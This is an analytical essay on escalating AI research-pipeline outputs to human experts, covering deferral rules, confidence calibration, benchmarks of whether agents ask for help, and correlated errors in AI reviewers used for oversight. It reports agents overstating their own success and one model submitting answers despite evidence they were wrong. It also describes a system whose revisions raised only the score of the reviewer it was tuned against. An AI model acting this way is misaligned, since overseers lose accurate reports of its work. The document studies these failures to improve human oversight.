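An expert's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning, so f, the false alarm rate in the rule, rose from about 17 per cent to about 28 per cent. If the careful reviewer in the gene example had these false alarm rates, her threshold for p would rise from about 15 per cent to about 20 per cent.

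Mou and colleagues changed the rejector so that it compares the classifier's accuracy with the expert's accuracy at that moment. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a work session. Another tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can adapt when her performance departs from the usual pattern.

The first test involved sorting small photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Both versions beat a standard system that ignored time. The gain was about 3.4 percentage points for the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, and the smallest gain was about 0.9. The researchers then replayed the annotators' real answers and got similar improvements, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest improvement could have been due to chance.

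The second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The researchers took the pattern from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it so that differences between the methods would show. The system's average score for separating patients with and without a finding rose from 0.792 to about 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the method can exploit a change in accuracy when there is one, but it doesn't show how much real patients would gain. Mou and colleagues say that trials with real clinicians must come before any high-stakes use.

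A drawback of a fatigue-aware rule is that it reduces human oversight when the expert tires, because the system predicts that she will do badly and keeps more cases for itself. If the system overestimates its own accuracy, its errors then go unchecked. And because it learns how she is doing only from the cases it sends her, a system that rarely defers may not detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

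#### From X-rays to gene claims

The comparison between expert and system applies to research as well as medical images, but the training method mostly doesn't. The chest X-ray collection contains 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, with labels that the researchers could treat as correct. Training a rejector for causal genes would require many past claims, each with both a geneticist's judgment and a later experimental result. One such experiment can take months, so the operators may have replaced the model before they have enough results to train a rejector to predict its errors. A research group can still use the basic rule with rough estimates of p and m, but the resulting thresholds will also be rough.

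The feedback in Mou and colleagues' experiments also arrived after at most ten cases. Withholding it altogether reduced performance slightly, by at most 0.36 percentage points in the photograph test, but only because the simulated expert behaved as it had in training. A geneticist who moves from liver genes to brain genes won't follow her old pattern, and nobody will know for months whether her recent verdicts were right.

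In the standard setting, the expert answers the question without seeing the classifier's answer. But a scientist who reviews a pipeline's report reads its argument before answering. Verma and Nalisnick cite Tschandl and colleagues (2020), who found that AI systems can mislead physicians into wrong diagnoses even when the physicians start out confident. A geneticist's record on questions she answers from scratch may therefore understate her miss rate on persuasive reports.

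The scientist's answers are also harder to fit into a fixed list than those of a radiologist in these experiments, who says whether a finding is present or absent. The most useful reply to the question about gene A might be that both genes contribute, or that a particular experiment would settle the matter. A system whose only outputs are "gene A", "gene B" and "neither" could not score either reply.

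### More cases than hours

The basic rule treats each case separately, which assumes the expert always has time for another review. But the geneticist may have only 13 hours for a batch of claims, and the claims that pass the rule may need more. The pipeline should then rank those claims by the loss avoided per hour of review, p × L × (1 − m) ÷ c, and send them to her in that order until her time runs out.

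Here is an invented batch with a miss rate of 0.2 and no false alarms:

| Claim | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Review time | Loss avoided | Per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A causes heart disease | 40% | 50 h | 2 h | 16 h | 8.0 |
| Proposed drug target | 30% | 150 h | 6 h | 36 h | 6.0 |
| Dose for a planned experiment | 10% | 150 h | 4 h | 12 h | 3.0 |
| Minor effect in a subgroup | 50% | 5 h | 1 h | 2 h | 2.0 |
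| Replication of a known link | 10% | 20 h | 1 h | 1.6 h | 1.6 |
| Routine summary figure | 5% | 20 h | 1 h | 0.8 h | 0.8 |

The first four claims fill the 13 hours. A pipeline that escalated the most doubtful claims first would have started with the subgroup effect, where little is at stake. Reviewing the replication meets the basic rule, since one hour of review avoids 1.6 hours of loss, but there is no time left for it. The summary figure wouldn't be worth an hour of review even if the geneticist had time.

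The last claim she reviews is the subgroup effect, where an hour of her time avoids 2 hours of loss. A new claim should displace it only if reviewing it would avoid more loss per hour. The deferral rule therefore becomes p × L × (1 − m) > v × c, where v is the loss avoided per hour on the last claim, here 2. For a standard claim with L = 20 and c = 1, the threshold for p doubles from 6.25 to 12.5 per cent. A fourteenth hour of her time would go to the replication and avoid 1.6 hours of loss.

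Ranking works less well when reviews are long. If the geneticist had 9 hours, she could review the first two claims in 8, but the dose estimate wouldn't fit into the remaining hour. The pipeline would have to skip it and send her the subgroup effect.

A simpler approach is to cap the share of cases that go to a person. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related method, selective classification, which limits how often a system may decline to answer and doesn't assume a particular expert. A cap is easy to administer, but on its own it counts a six-hour review the same as a one-hour review. It also stays fixed when a batch contains unusually important claims, whereas a price would let the pipeline use more hours.

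### When the queue keeps growing

The threshold for handing a claim to a scientist works only if it rises with demand for the scientist's time. Suppose 20 claims a week pass the threshold, each needs an hour of review, and a geneticist has 12 hours a week for them. The queue grows by 8 claims a week. After ten weeks it holds 80 claims, and a new one will wait almost seven weeks if she takes them in order. After a year it holds 416, and the wait is about 35 weeks.

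Long waits also reduce the value of each review. Suppose a wrong claim about gene A would waste its 20 hours at 2 hours a week, as other agents build on it. If p is 30 per cent, a careful review on the first day avoids 4.8 hours of loss. After seven weeks, 14 of the 20 hours have already been lost, and the same review avoids only 1.4. After nine weeks it avoids less than half an hour and is no longer worth doing. A geneticist who works through the queue in order would therefore spend much of her time on claims that have already done their damage.

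The pipeline could stop all work that depends on gene A until the scientist reviews the claim, but in this example that would delay good research 70 per cent of the time, when the claim is right. It is usually better to raise the threshold for review until only 12 claims a week reach her, and to mark the other eight as unreviewed so that later agents and readers don't mistake them for approved results.

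#### Weeks of output, months of review

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe their own backlog in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of commercially available coding agents a scope, such as one topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks, using one machine and subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical fields, 22 of them complete drafts, along with 8 proposals for laboratory programmes. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

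Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a person would need about three working days to check each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness. The total is about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work. They think this is more likely too low than too high, since three days is short for a careful check of a paper-length draft. They haven't done the work they are estimating, so the figure could be well off in either direction. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest.

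They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For these scientists, c is already a large part of the effort AI-assisted research requires.

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) handled the volume of AI-written papers by having people read only some of them. Their system, also called ScientistTwo, turns a machine-learning problem into a finished paper without human help. They ran it on 107 problems from published papers, and it produced 86 new papers. On the subset for which they measured costs, each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,765. Two AI reviewers scored all 86 papers, while nine human reviewers read 33. The humans rated those 33 about as good overall as accepted papers by human authors, but slightly worse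 on the soundness of their methods.

The human readers got all the papers that came from one conference's problems, regardless of how likely each paper was to be wrong or how much damage it would do. That is reasonable for an evaluation, because hand-picking doubtful papers would have made the system look worse than it is. But the other 53 papers received only automated reviews.

The AI reviewers' scores would also be a risky basis for choosing which papers people should read. ScientistTwo revises its drafts in response to one of the two reviewers, ScholarPeer. On 49 of the papers, a second round of revision raised the share that ScholarPeer would accept from 79.6 to 93.9 per cent. The system had not used the other reviewer during development, and the share that reviewer would accept fell slightly, from 73.5 to 69.4 per cent. A pipeline that treated ScholarPeer's approval as a sign of low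 p would have escalated fewer papers after that round, without independent evidence that they had improved.

#### 722 manuscripts

The largest backlog of AI results awaiting expert review may so far be in mathematics. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of its internal models had resolved more than 100 open problems, in addition to its claimed result on the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from that model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each manuscript took three working days to check, one person would need more than eight years, and no one person has the expertise to check them all.

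Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean. These lower c as well as p, because a mathematician can check such a result's correctness just by comparing the formal statement with the claim in the paper. OpenAI has warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so time spent checking those would probably prevent more loss, unless many other papers will build on a formally proved result.

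A machine check lowers p only to the extent that the checker is sound. In one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's projects, the agents computed bounds for optimisation problems, along with certificates that a separate checker could verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems. A later agent then found that the checker had been accepting invalid steps. After the repair, only 188 of the original bounds passed, although none of the others turned out to be false. A new run certified 203. An expert who spent an hour on the checker would have dealt with all 269 certificates at once, so the checker would have ranked far above any single bound in loss avoided per hour.

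## Low confidence as a reason to escalate

The deferral rule requires an estimate of p, the chance that a result is wrong, and the obvious source is the system that produced the result. If the analysis agent is 60 per cent confident that gene A causes heart disease, p is 40 per cent and the claim goes to the geneticist. If it is 99 per cent confident, p is 1 per cent and the claim stays in the pipeline. Whether that is sensible depends on how the 99 per cent was measured, because developers use the word "confidence" for at least four different measurements.

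### Four signals called confidence

| Signal | How the pipeline gets it | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks the model for a number | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | The model gives high numbers to nearly everything |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities behind each word the model wrote | How predictable the wording was | A false claim comes in standard phrasing |
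| Variation across runs | Puts the same question many times and counts matching answers | How consistently the model reaches one answer | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Separate estimate of success | Has another model judge the task or the finished work | How promising the work looks to that model | Wrong work looks plausible, or both models share a blind spot |

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. Two common summaries of these probabilities are the *entropy*, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates, and the *margin*, the gap between the top two. A narrow margin is a useful warning when the model is about to name the causal gene and gives "A" 50 per cent and "B" 45 per cent, but not when it is choosing between "suggests" and "indicates", which has nothing to do with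 genetics. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* therefore treats token probabilities as raw evidence that developers must compare with past results before using it as a confidence score. Many commercial services also return these probabilities late or not at all.

Comparing answers across repeated runs avoids the wording problem. If 31 of 50 runs name gene A, the confidence in that answer is 62 per cent. For free-text answers, a method called *semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same conclusion count as one. But repetition exposes only mistakes that vary between runs. If every run reads a table that lacks the liver data for gene B, all 50 may wrongly name gene A.

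The categories can overlap, since a second agent may give its estimate of success as a stated probability.

A signal can also be well calibrated but useless for choosing what to escalate. A pipeline that is right 35 per cent of the time and reports 35 per cent confidence in every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct claims from incorrect ones. The ability to do this is called *discrimination*. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

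### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' stated probabilities of success on 100 programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and the researchers used automated tests to check whether each attempt had worked. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers asked for estimates before each attempt, at three points during it and after it. In one version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

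| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate in the table is far too high. In the ordinary final review, 72 per cent of failed attempts received an estimate of 70 per cent or more. A rule that sent a person every attempt with an estimate below 70 per cent would have sent none of these. The bug hunt cut the share to 45 per cent, at roughly twice the cost per task.

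Discrimination was also poor. In the ordinary final review it ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, barely better than guesswork. Estimates made before any work existed did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the agent had less to go on. With 100 tasks the difference could be chance, but it went the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that when the agent sees finished work, its estimate shifts towards how plausible the work looks. For example, before work began on adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success and named not knowing the exact name of an internal option as the main risk. After seeing a tidy solution, which in fact failed, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent.

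A pipeline with records of past outcomes can correct confidence estimates that are too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical rescaling reduced the average gap between estimate and outcome to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug hunt. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates. When the order is close to random, the corrected estimates all end up near 35 per cent, and a threshold then escalates either almost everything or almost nothing.

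Falling confidence during a task was no better as a reason to escalate. Claude's confidence estimates dropped between the first and last checkpoints on 97 per cent of tasks, so a rule that called a scientist whenever confidence fell would have called one on nearly every task. The estimates also dropped about as much on the successes as on the failures.

All three models have newer versions, so the size of the gap may have changed. Research claims are probably harder to judge than code because often no test settles whether the work succeeded, which leaves no quick way to correct the estimates.

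### A running estimate

A pipeline can estimate confidence before an answer is finished, rather than only at the end. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes a method called *Bayesian self-escalation*, which updates an estimate of a small model's chance of success as it writes. When the estimate gets too low, the method hands the question to a stronger model rather than to a person.

The method works as follows:

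1. The estimate starts at the small model's usual success rate, for example 60 per cent, which is odds of 3 to 2.
2. After each token, the system looks up how common the observed signal, such as high entropy, was in past answers that turned out right and in those that turned out wrong.
3. It multiplies the odds by the ratio. If the signal was twice as common in wrong answers, the odds halve to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A second such signal brings them to 3 to 8, or 27 per cent.
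4. If the estimate is below the threshold for that point in the answer, the small model stops and passes on the question with its work so far.

The confidence threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and handovers. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a handover carries a penalty of 0.15 and the stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time. The average penalty for handing over is then 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. When the small model has finished, it should keep its answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.25, so the final threshold is 75 per cent. Earlier thresholds can be much lower, because waiting for one more token adds little penalty and brings more evidence. In a simulation with these penalties, the thresholds rose from 2 to 8 per cent over the course of the answer and jumped to 75 per cent only at the end. If the recipient were an equally accurate scientist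 and the handover penalty were 0.5, the final threshold would be 40 per cent.

The whole procedure depends on step 2. If some wrong answers produce the same signals as right ones, the estimate rises as the model writes them. In the simulation, when 30 per cent of wrong answers were given the same signals as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent and the share of questions handed over fell from 47 to 37 per cent. Someone who watched only the escalation rate would have thought the system needed less help.

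No choice of threshold can fix this, because the system can't tell the disguised answers from the good ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* also proves that if the threshold is set where keeping the answer and handing it over have the same expected loss, poor estimates add at most the loss from a wrong answer multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. If a wrong gene claim wastes 20 hours and the average gap is 10 percentage points, the limit is 2 hours per claim. Improving the estimates is therefore likely to save more time than improving the stopping rule.

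A small test with real models gave encouraging results. On 257 short programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3 per cent and the larger one 80.9 per cent. The system handed a task over whenever the estimate fell below 50 per cent. This happened on 37 per cent of tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through the answer, and the system got 74.7 per cent of all tasks right. It used about as many tokens in total as the small model alone, although this count treats the larger model's tokens as no more expensive. Discrimination rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so early handovers relied on the weakest evidence. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no handover rule could have solved those. The test used one pair of small models and a fixed threshold, so it did not test the changing thresholds from the theory.

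### Doubt that computation can't remove

None of these signals shows what would settle the doubt. The analysis agent might be 60 per cent confident because some patients may appear twice, which a rerun can settle. It might also be 60 per cent confident because the data fit gene A and gene B equally well, in which case more computation on the same data won't help.

A confidence threshold doesn't distinguish questions that more computation can resolve from questions that need an experiment, so a low score may trigger more computation for either kind. When the question needs an experiment, the extra runs can be misleading as well as wasteful. Fifty more runs might all select gene A and raise the confidence score without adding any evidence about gene B.

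The outside information an agent needs may also not exist yet. A hospital can say whether it recorded some patients under two numbers, but nobody can look up which gene is responsible. The experiments on whether agents ask when they should deal almost entirely with facts or permissions that somebody could supply.

### Whether agents know when to ask

HiL-Bench, a test from the company Scale AI, removes information from tasks and measures whether agents notice. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues had trained annotators plant three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42 per cent are missing facts, 36 per cent are ambiguous requests and 22 per cent are contradictions. One database task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining how short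 a quick stop is. An agent can't find the definition by searching, and there are too many possible values to guess.

The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5 per cent of the time without help and at least one model solved it about 90 per cent of the time when given all the missing information. Failures on these tasks therefore come mainly from models not asking for the information they need.

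Many gaps become visible only after work begins. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its database questions without seeing the database, it resolved 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could see it. A pipeline that collects all its questions before a run would miss most gaps of this kind.

Agents ask through a tool that stands in for a person. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of planted gaps. It returns the missing information if the question targets one of them, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

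- precision: the share of the agent's questions that target a gap
- recall: the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This formula gives a low score to agents that ask the user too many questions. If an agent asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80 per cent, its precision is 8 per cent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

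The next table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
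| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps resolves all four only about 14 per cent of the time.

On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, even though the tasks contained four gaps on average. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36 per cent of its questions addressed a gap. Claude sometimes noticed a problem and submitted its answer anyway. In 8 of 20 failed database runs where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it did so despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong and a tool for asking questions. An escalation rule that relies on an agent to report its doubts would have missed those 8 runs.

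Newer models have done somewhat better. GPT-5.5, the strongest on the benchmark's published leaderboard, solved 29 per cent of all tasks when it had to ask. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), reported best results of around 30 per cent, compared with 80 to 90 per cent with full information.

#### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it earned up to 1 more point based on the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question raised the model's expected score if the question had more than a one-in-four chance of finding a gap. A larger penalty would suit a laboratory where expert time is scarce.

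After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, resolved more gaps and solved more tasks on 30 new ones. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that asking questions is partly a general skill, although 30 tasks per field is a small test. The researchers published the gains as a chart without exact figures.

The training works because the annotators know where the gaps are. When the question is whether gene A or gene B is the right answer, nobody has a list of the right things to ask. HiL-Bench also mostly tests clarifying questions, and an agent that learns to ask what "quick" means won't necessarily recognise that two genes fit its data equally well.

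#### Judging and acting

A model may say it would ask and then not do so. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about everyday office work, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone or who will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently.

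Ten models judged all the scenarios, then carried out 48 of them as tasks with simulated tools and the option to ask the user. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but ended only 4.2 per cent of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0 and 6.7 per cent.

Pochampally doesn't name a cause for the drop. In the tasks, the model saw no proposed action, had to construct its own, and got no reminder about permission, and any of these could explain the drop. Even so, a developer who tests an escalation prompt by showing a model finished cases and asking "Would you consult an expert here?" may overestimate how often it will consult one during a task. How often a model chose to act also varied with the wording of the question, by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points across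 five equivalent versions, depending on the model.

Models did much better when a written rule determined whether to act or ask. Three of them followed such rules with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, averaged over both kinds of case. This favours explicit conditions, such as "ask a geneticist if the causal gene is still disputed after the data checks", over an instruction to ask when unsure. But the rules covered invented or retail tasks, with conditions that were easy to verify, and it is harder for an agent to judge whether a scientific dispute is still open.

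#### Forcing an agent to ask

The experiment by Emami and colleagues in which a GPT-5-mini agent asked only one question comes closest to a research pipeline. Each of its ten discovery tasks ran from an idea to a written report, and the researchers compared three versions:

| Version | Questions in ten tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tool available, with encouragement to use it | 1 | 0.36 |
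| Instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent could choose whether to ask, it tended to make assumptions instead, even when it lacked an important resource. When it had to ask, it requested an assessment of its work in 71 per cent of its questions and a correction in only 4 per cent.

No scientist answered the agent's questions. Each one got an automatic message telling the agent to continue, so the falling scores don't show that scientists' answers do harm. Constant interruption may explain the drop from 0.39 to 0.24, but with ten tasks even that is uncertain. The more informative result is that the agent asked only one question voluntarily, since the quality of the replies can't explain why it asked so rarely.

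### Sending doubtful cases to people

A pipeline can also escalate every case whose confidence score falls below a threshold, rather than leaving the decision to the agent. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, each with a high-quality human label of factually accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers' AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict as the answer. The share of runs that agreed with that answer became the confidence score, which was fairly well calibrated.

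The human raters were crowd workers who had passed a check of general competence but weren't experts in fact-checking. Each sentence got about 5.5 human ratings, and the majority decided. The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the human majority did better, with 71.3 per cent right against the AI's 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdict for those 280 and the AI verdict for the rest gave the right answer on 89.3 per cent of all the sentences.

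The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). It may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked a threshold that gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. As the theory of learning to defer predicts, the handoff helped even though the people did worse than the model overall.

The raters' accuracy also depended on what they were shown. In a further round, some worked alone and others got help from the AI rater in one of nine forms. Individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences was 69.3 per cent without help and 73.3 per cent with the AI's search results and selected quotations. When the raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. In a larger follow-up, raters who saw quotations but no verdict reached a majority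 accuracy of 84.5 per cent on these sentences, which brought the combined figure to 91.3 per cent. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence reduced their accuracy.

A geneticist knows far more about her subject than a crowd worker does about fact-checking, so the best form of help for her may be different. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about putting the pipeline's verdict and confidence at the top of an escalated question.

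### The confident mistake

In the same experiment, a confidence threshold would have missed more than half of the AI rater's errors. The AI rater was 87.7 per cent accurate on 1,918 sentences, so it made about 236 mistakes. About 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 had confidence above 62 per cent, so no human rater in the combined system would have seen them. Even if the people had been right every time, the combined accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5 per cent.

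The threshold was still a good way to choose sentences for review. The 280 it selected made up 15 per cent of the total but contained 47 per cent of the mistakes, about three times as many as a random selection would have. Raising the threshold to catch the rest would soon have reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues report gains for thresholds below 0.74. At high confidence the AI was more accurate than the raters, who would have overturned more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Experts who raised fewer false alarms could use a higher threshold if they had time to review the extra sentences.

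If the confidence score is well calibrated for the kind of claim being checked, a threshold can limit the error rate among the claims the pipeline accepts. If it accepts only claims with at least 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 5 per cent of them should be wrong. Among 2,000 accepted claims, that could still be 100 mistakes, and the score doesn't show which claims are wrong. The threshold also doesn't guarantee that most mistakes reach an expert. When nearly all claims have high confidence, the accepted claims can contain more mistakes in total than the doubtful ones, even with a low error rate.

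The limit also stops holding when the questions change. Suppose developers calibrated the analysis agent's score on well-studied liver genes, and the agent moves on to brain genes, where 7 per cent of the claims it scores at 99 per cent are wrong, instead of 1 per cent. With 20 hours at stake on each claim and a reviewer who misses 20 per cent of errors, the pipeline calculates that an hour of review would avoid an expected loss of 0.16 hours, so it accepts the claims. The true figure is 1.12 hours, which would justify the review. The pipeline can't detect the change from the confidence scores, which are still 99 per cent. It would need outcomes from brain genes, or an audit sample of the claims it had accepted.

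## Disagreement between AI systems as a reason to escalate

A system can be highly confident in a wrong answer, so its confidence score won't always reveal a mistake. A second system may expose the mistake by giving a different answer. If the analysis agent is 99 per cent confident in gene A and a reviewer agent names gene B, at least one of them is wrong, and the pipeline can detect the conflict without any record of past results. How much this helps depends on what the two systems disagree about and how often they make the same mistakes.

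### Four kinds of dispute

| Subject of the dispute | Example from the gene case | Check that may settle it | Who decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Does any patient appear twice? | A rerun, or a look at the source | Whoever keeps the data |
| A method | Should the analysis adjust for cholesterol levels? | Sometimes a test on simulated or held-out data | A statistician |
| What the evidence shows | Do the data point to gene A or gene B? | A new experiment, if the pipeline can run one | A geneticist |
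| What the question means | Does "heart disease" include heart failure? | None | Whoever commissioned the work |

Disputes over facts should go to an external check first, and most of them need no scientist. A simulation can settle some disputes over method by showing which method recovers a known effect, but sometimes both methods are sound and answer different questions. For example, an analysis that adjusts for cholesterol leaves out any effect that gene A has through cholesterol. Whether to adjust depends on which effect the operators want to know about, so this dispute is partly about what the question means.

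Two agents may agree on the data and still draw different conclusions from it. If the pipeline can't run an experiment to distinguish between those conclusions, the question should go to a scientist.

A disagreement about what a question means can easily look like a disagreement about facts. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) raises the possibility that people and models judge studies differently because the checklist items are ambiguous. If so, clearer items would remove the disagreement, while an expert's answer to an ambiguous item would not help with the next study.

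Some disagreements are only about wording. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), four models each extracted 22 details from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four answers differed as text on 345 items, but for 96.2 per cent of these, at least one answer matched the experts' in meaning. For one detail, the main performance measure, no model matched the experts' exact wording in any article, although the models found the right measure in about 90 per cent of articles. A pipeline that compares raw text would send people many such disagreements, so it should compare meanings first.

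### Why disagreement should reveal errors

The case for escalating on disagreement has three premises:

1. The reviewers answer the same question, and it has one right answer.
2. Each reviewer is right more often than wrong.
3. The reviewers make their mistakes independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

The first premise alone implies that every dispute contains at least one error. But a pipeline that escalates only disputes also relies on errors usually leading to disputes, which depends on the third premise. If reviewers tend to be wrong about the same claims, they will often agree on a wrong answer.

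The second and third premises are conditions of the *Condorcet jury theorem* of 1785, under which a majority vote gets more accurate as more such voters join. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) applies the theorem to language models that select papers for a review. A majority vote can't resolve a dispute between only two models. High agreement between them may mean that both are reliable or that both make the same mistakes.

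The first premise fails when the dispute is about meaning, and the second can fail on very hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three standard question sets, all eight answers agreed on 55 to 59 per cent of questions, and 13.4 to 22.3 per cent of the agreed answers were wrong. On a harder set written to test expert knowledge, all eight agreed on 29 per cent of questions, and 79.0 per cent of the agreed answers were wrong.

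### Three reviewers and 1,000 claims

The third premise matters most, as an invented example shows. Three reviewer agents each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 1,000 gene claims, and each gets 100 wrong, either by approving a false claim or by rejecting a true one.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about a claim is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so all three are wrong on about 1 of the 1,000 claims.

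Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a database that lacks the liver data for gene B. All three agents are then wrong on the same 50 claims, and each makes another 50 errors independently among the remaining 950.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 808 |
| One wrong | 243 | 135 |
| Two wrong | 27 | 7 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 |
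| Disputed claims | 270 | 142 |

The shared errors reduce the number of disputes from 270 to 142, which makes the panel look more reliable. But 50 of the 858 unanimous verdicts are now wrong, or 5.8 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent before. A pipeline that escalates only disputes would never send these 50 errors to a scientist, even if she had time to review them.

Shared errors also make disputes a poorer guide to where the systems are wrong. When errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 27 of 270 disputes, or 10 per cent, so a disputed claim deserves far more attention than a unanimous one. When errors are shared, the majority is wrong in only about 5 per cent of disputes, slightly less often than when all three systems agree. A scientist who checked the majority's verdict on disputed claims would then find no more errors than if she checked claims at random.

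Real claims vary in difficulty. Some are hard enough that AI systems can both make the same mistakes and disagree about them, so disputed claims usually contain more errors than agreed ones.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Accurate reviewers agree often simply because they are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this, called *error consistency*:

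error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two reviewers "agree" on a claim if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent reviewers with 90 per cent accuracy agree on 82 per cent of claims by chance (81 per cent both right, 1 per cent both wrong). In the invented example with shared errors, any two reviewers agree on 90.5 per cent, so their score is (0.905 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.47. Independent reviewers would score 0, and reviewers who made exactly the same errors would score 1.

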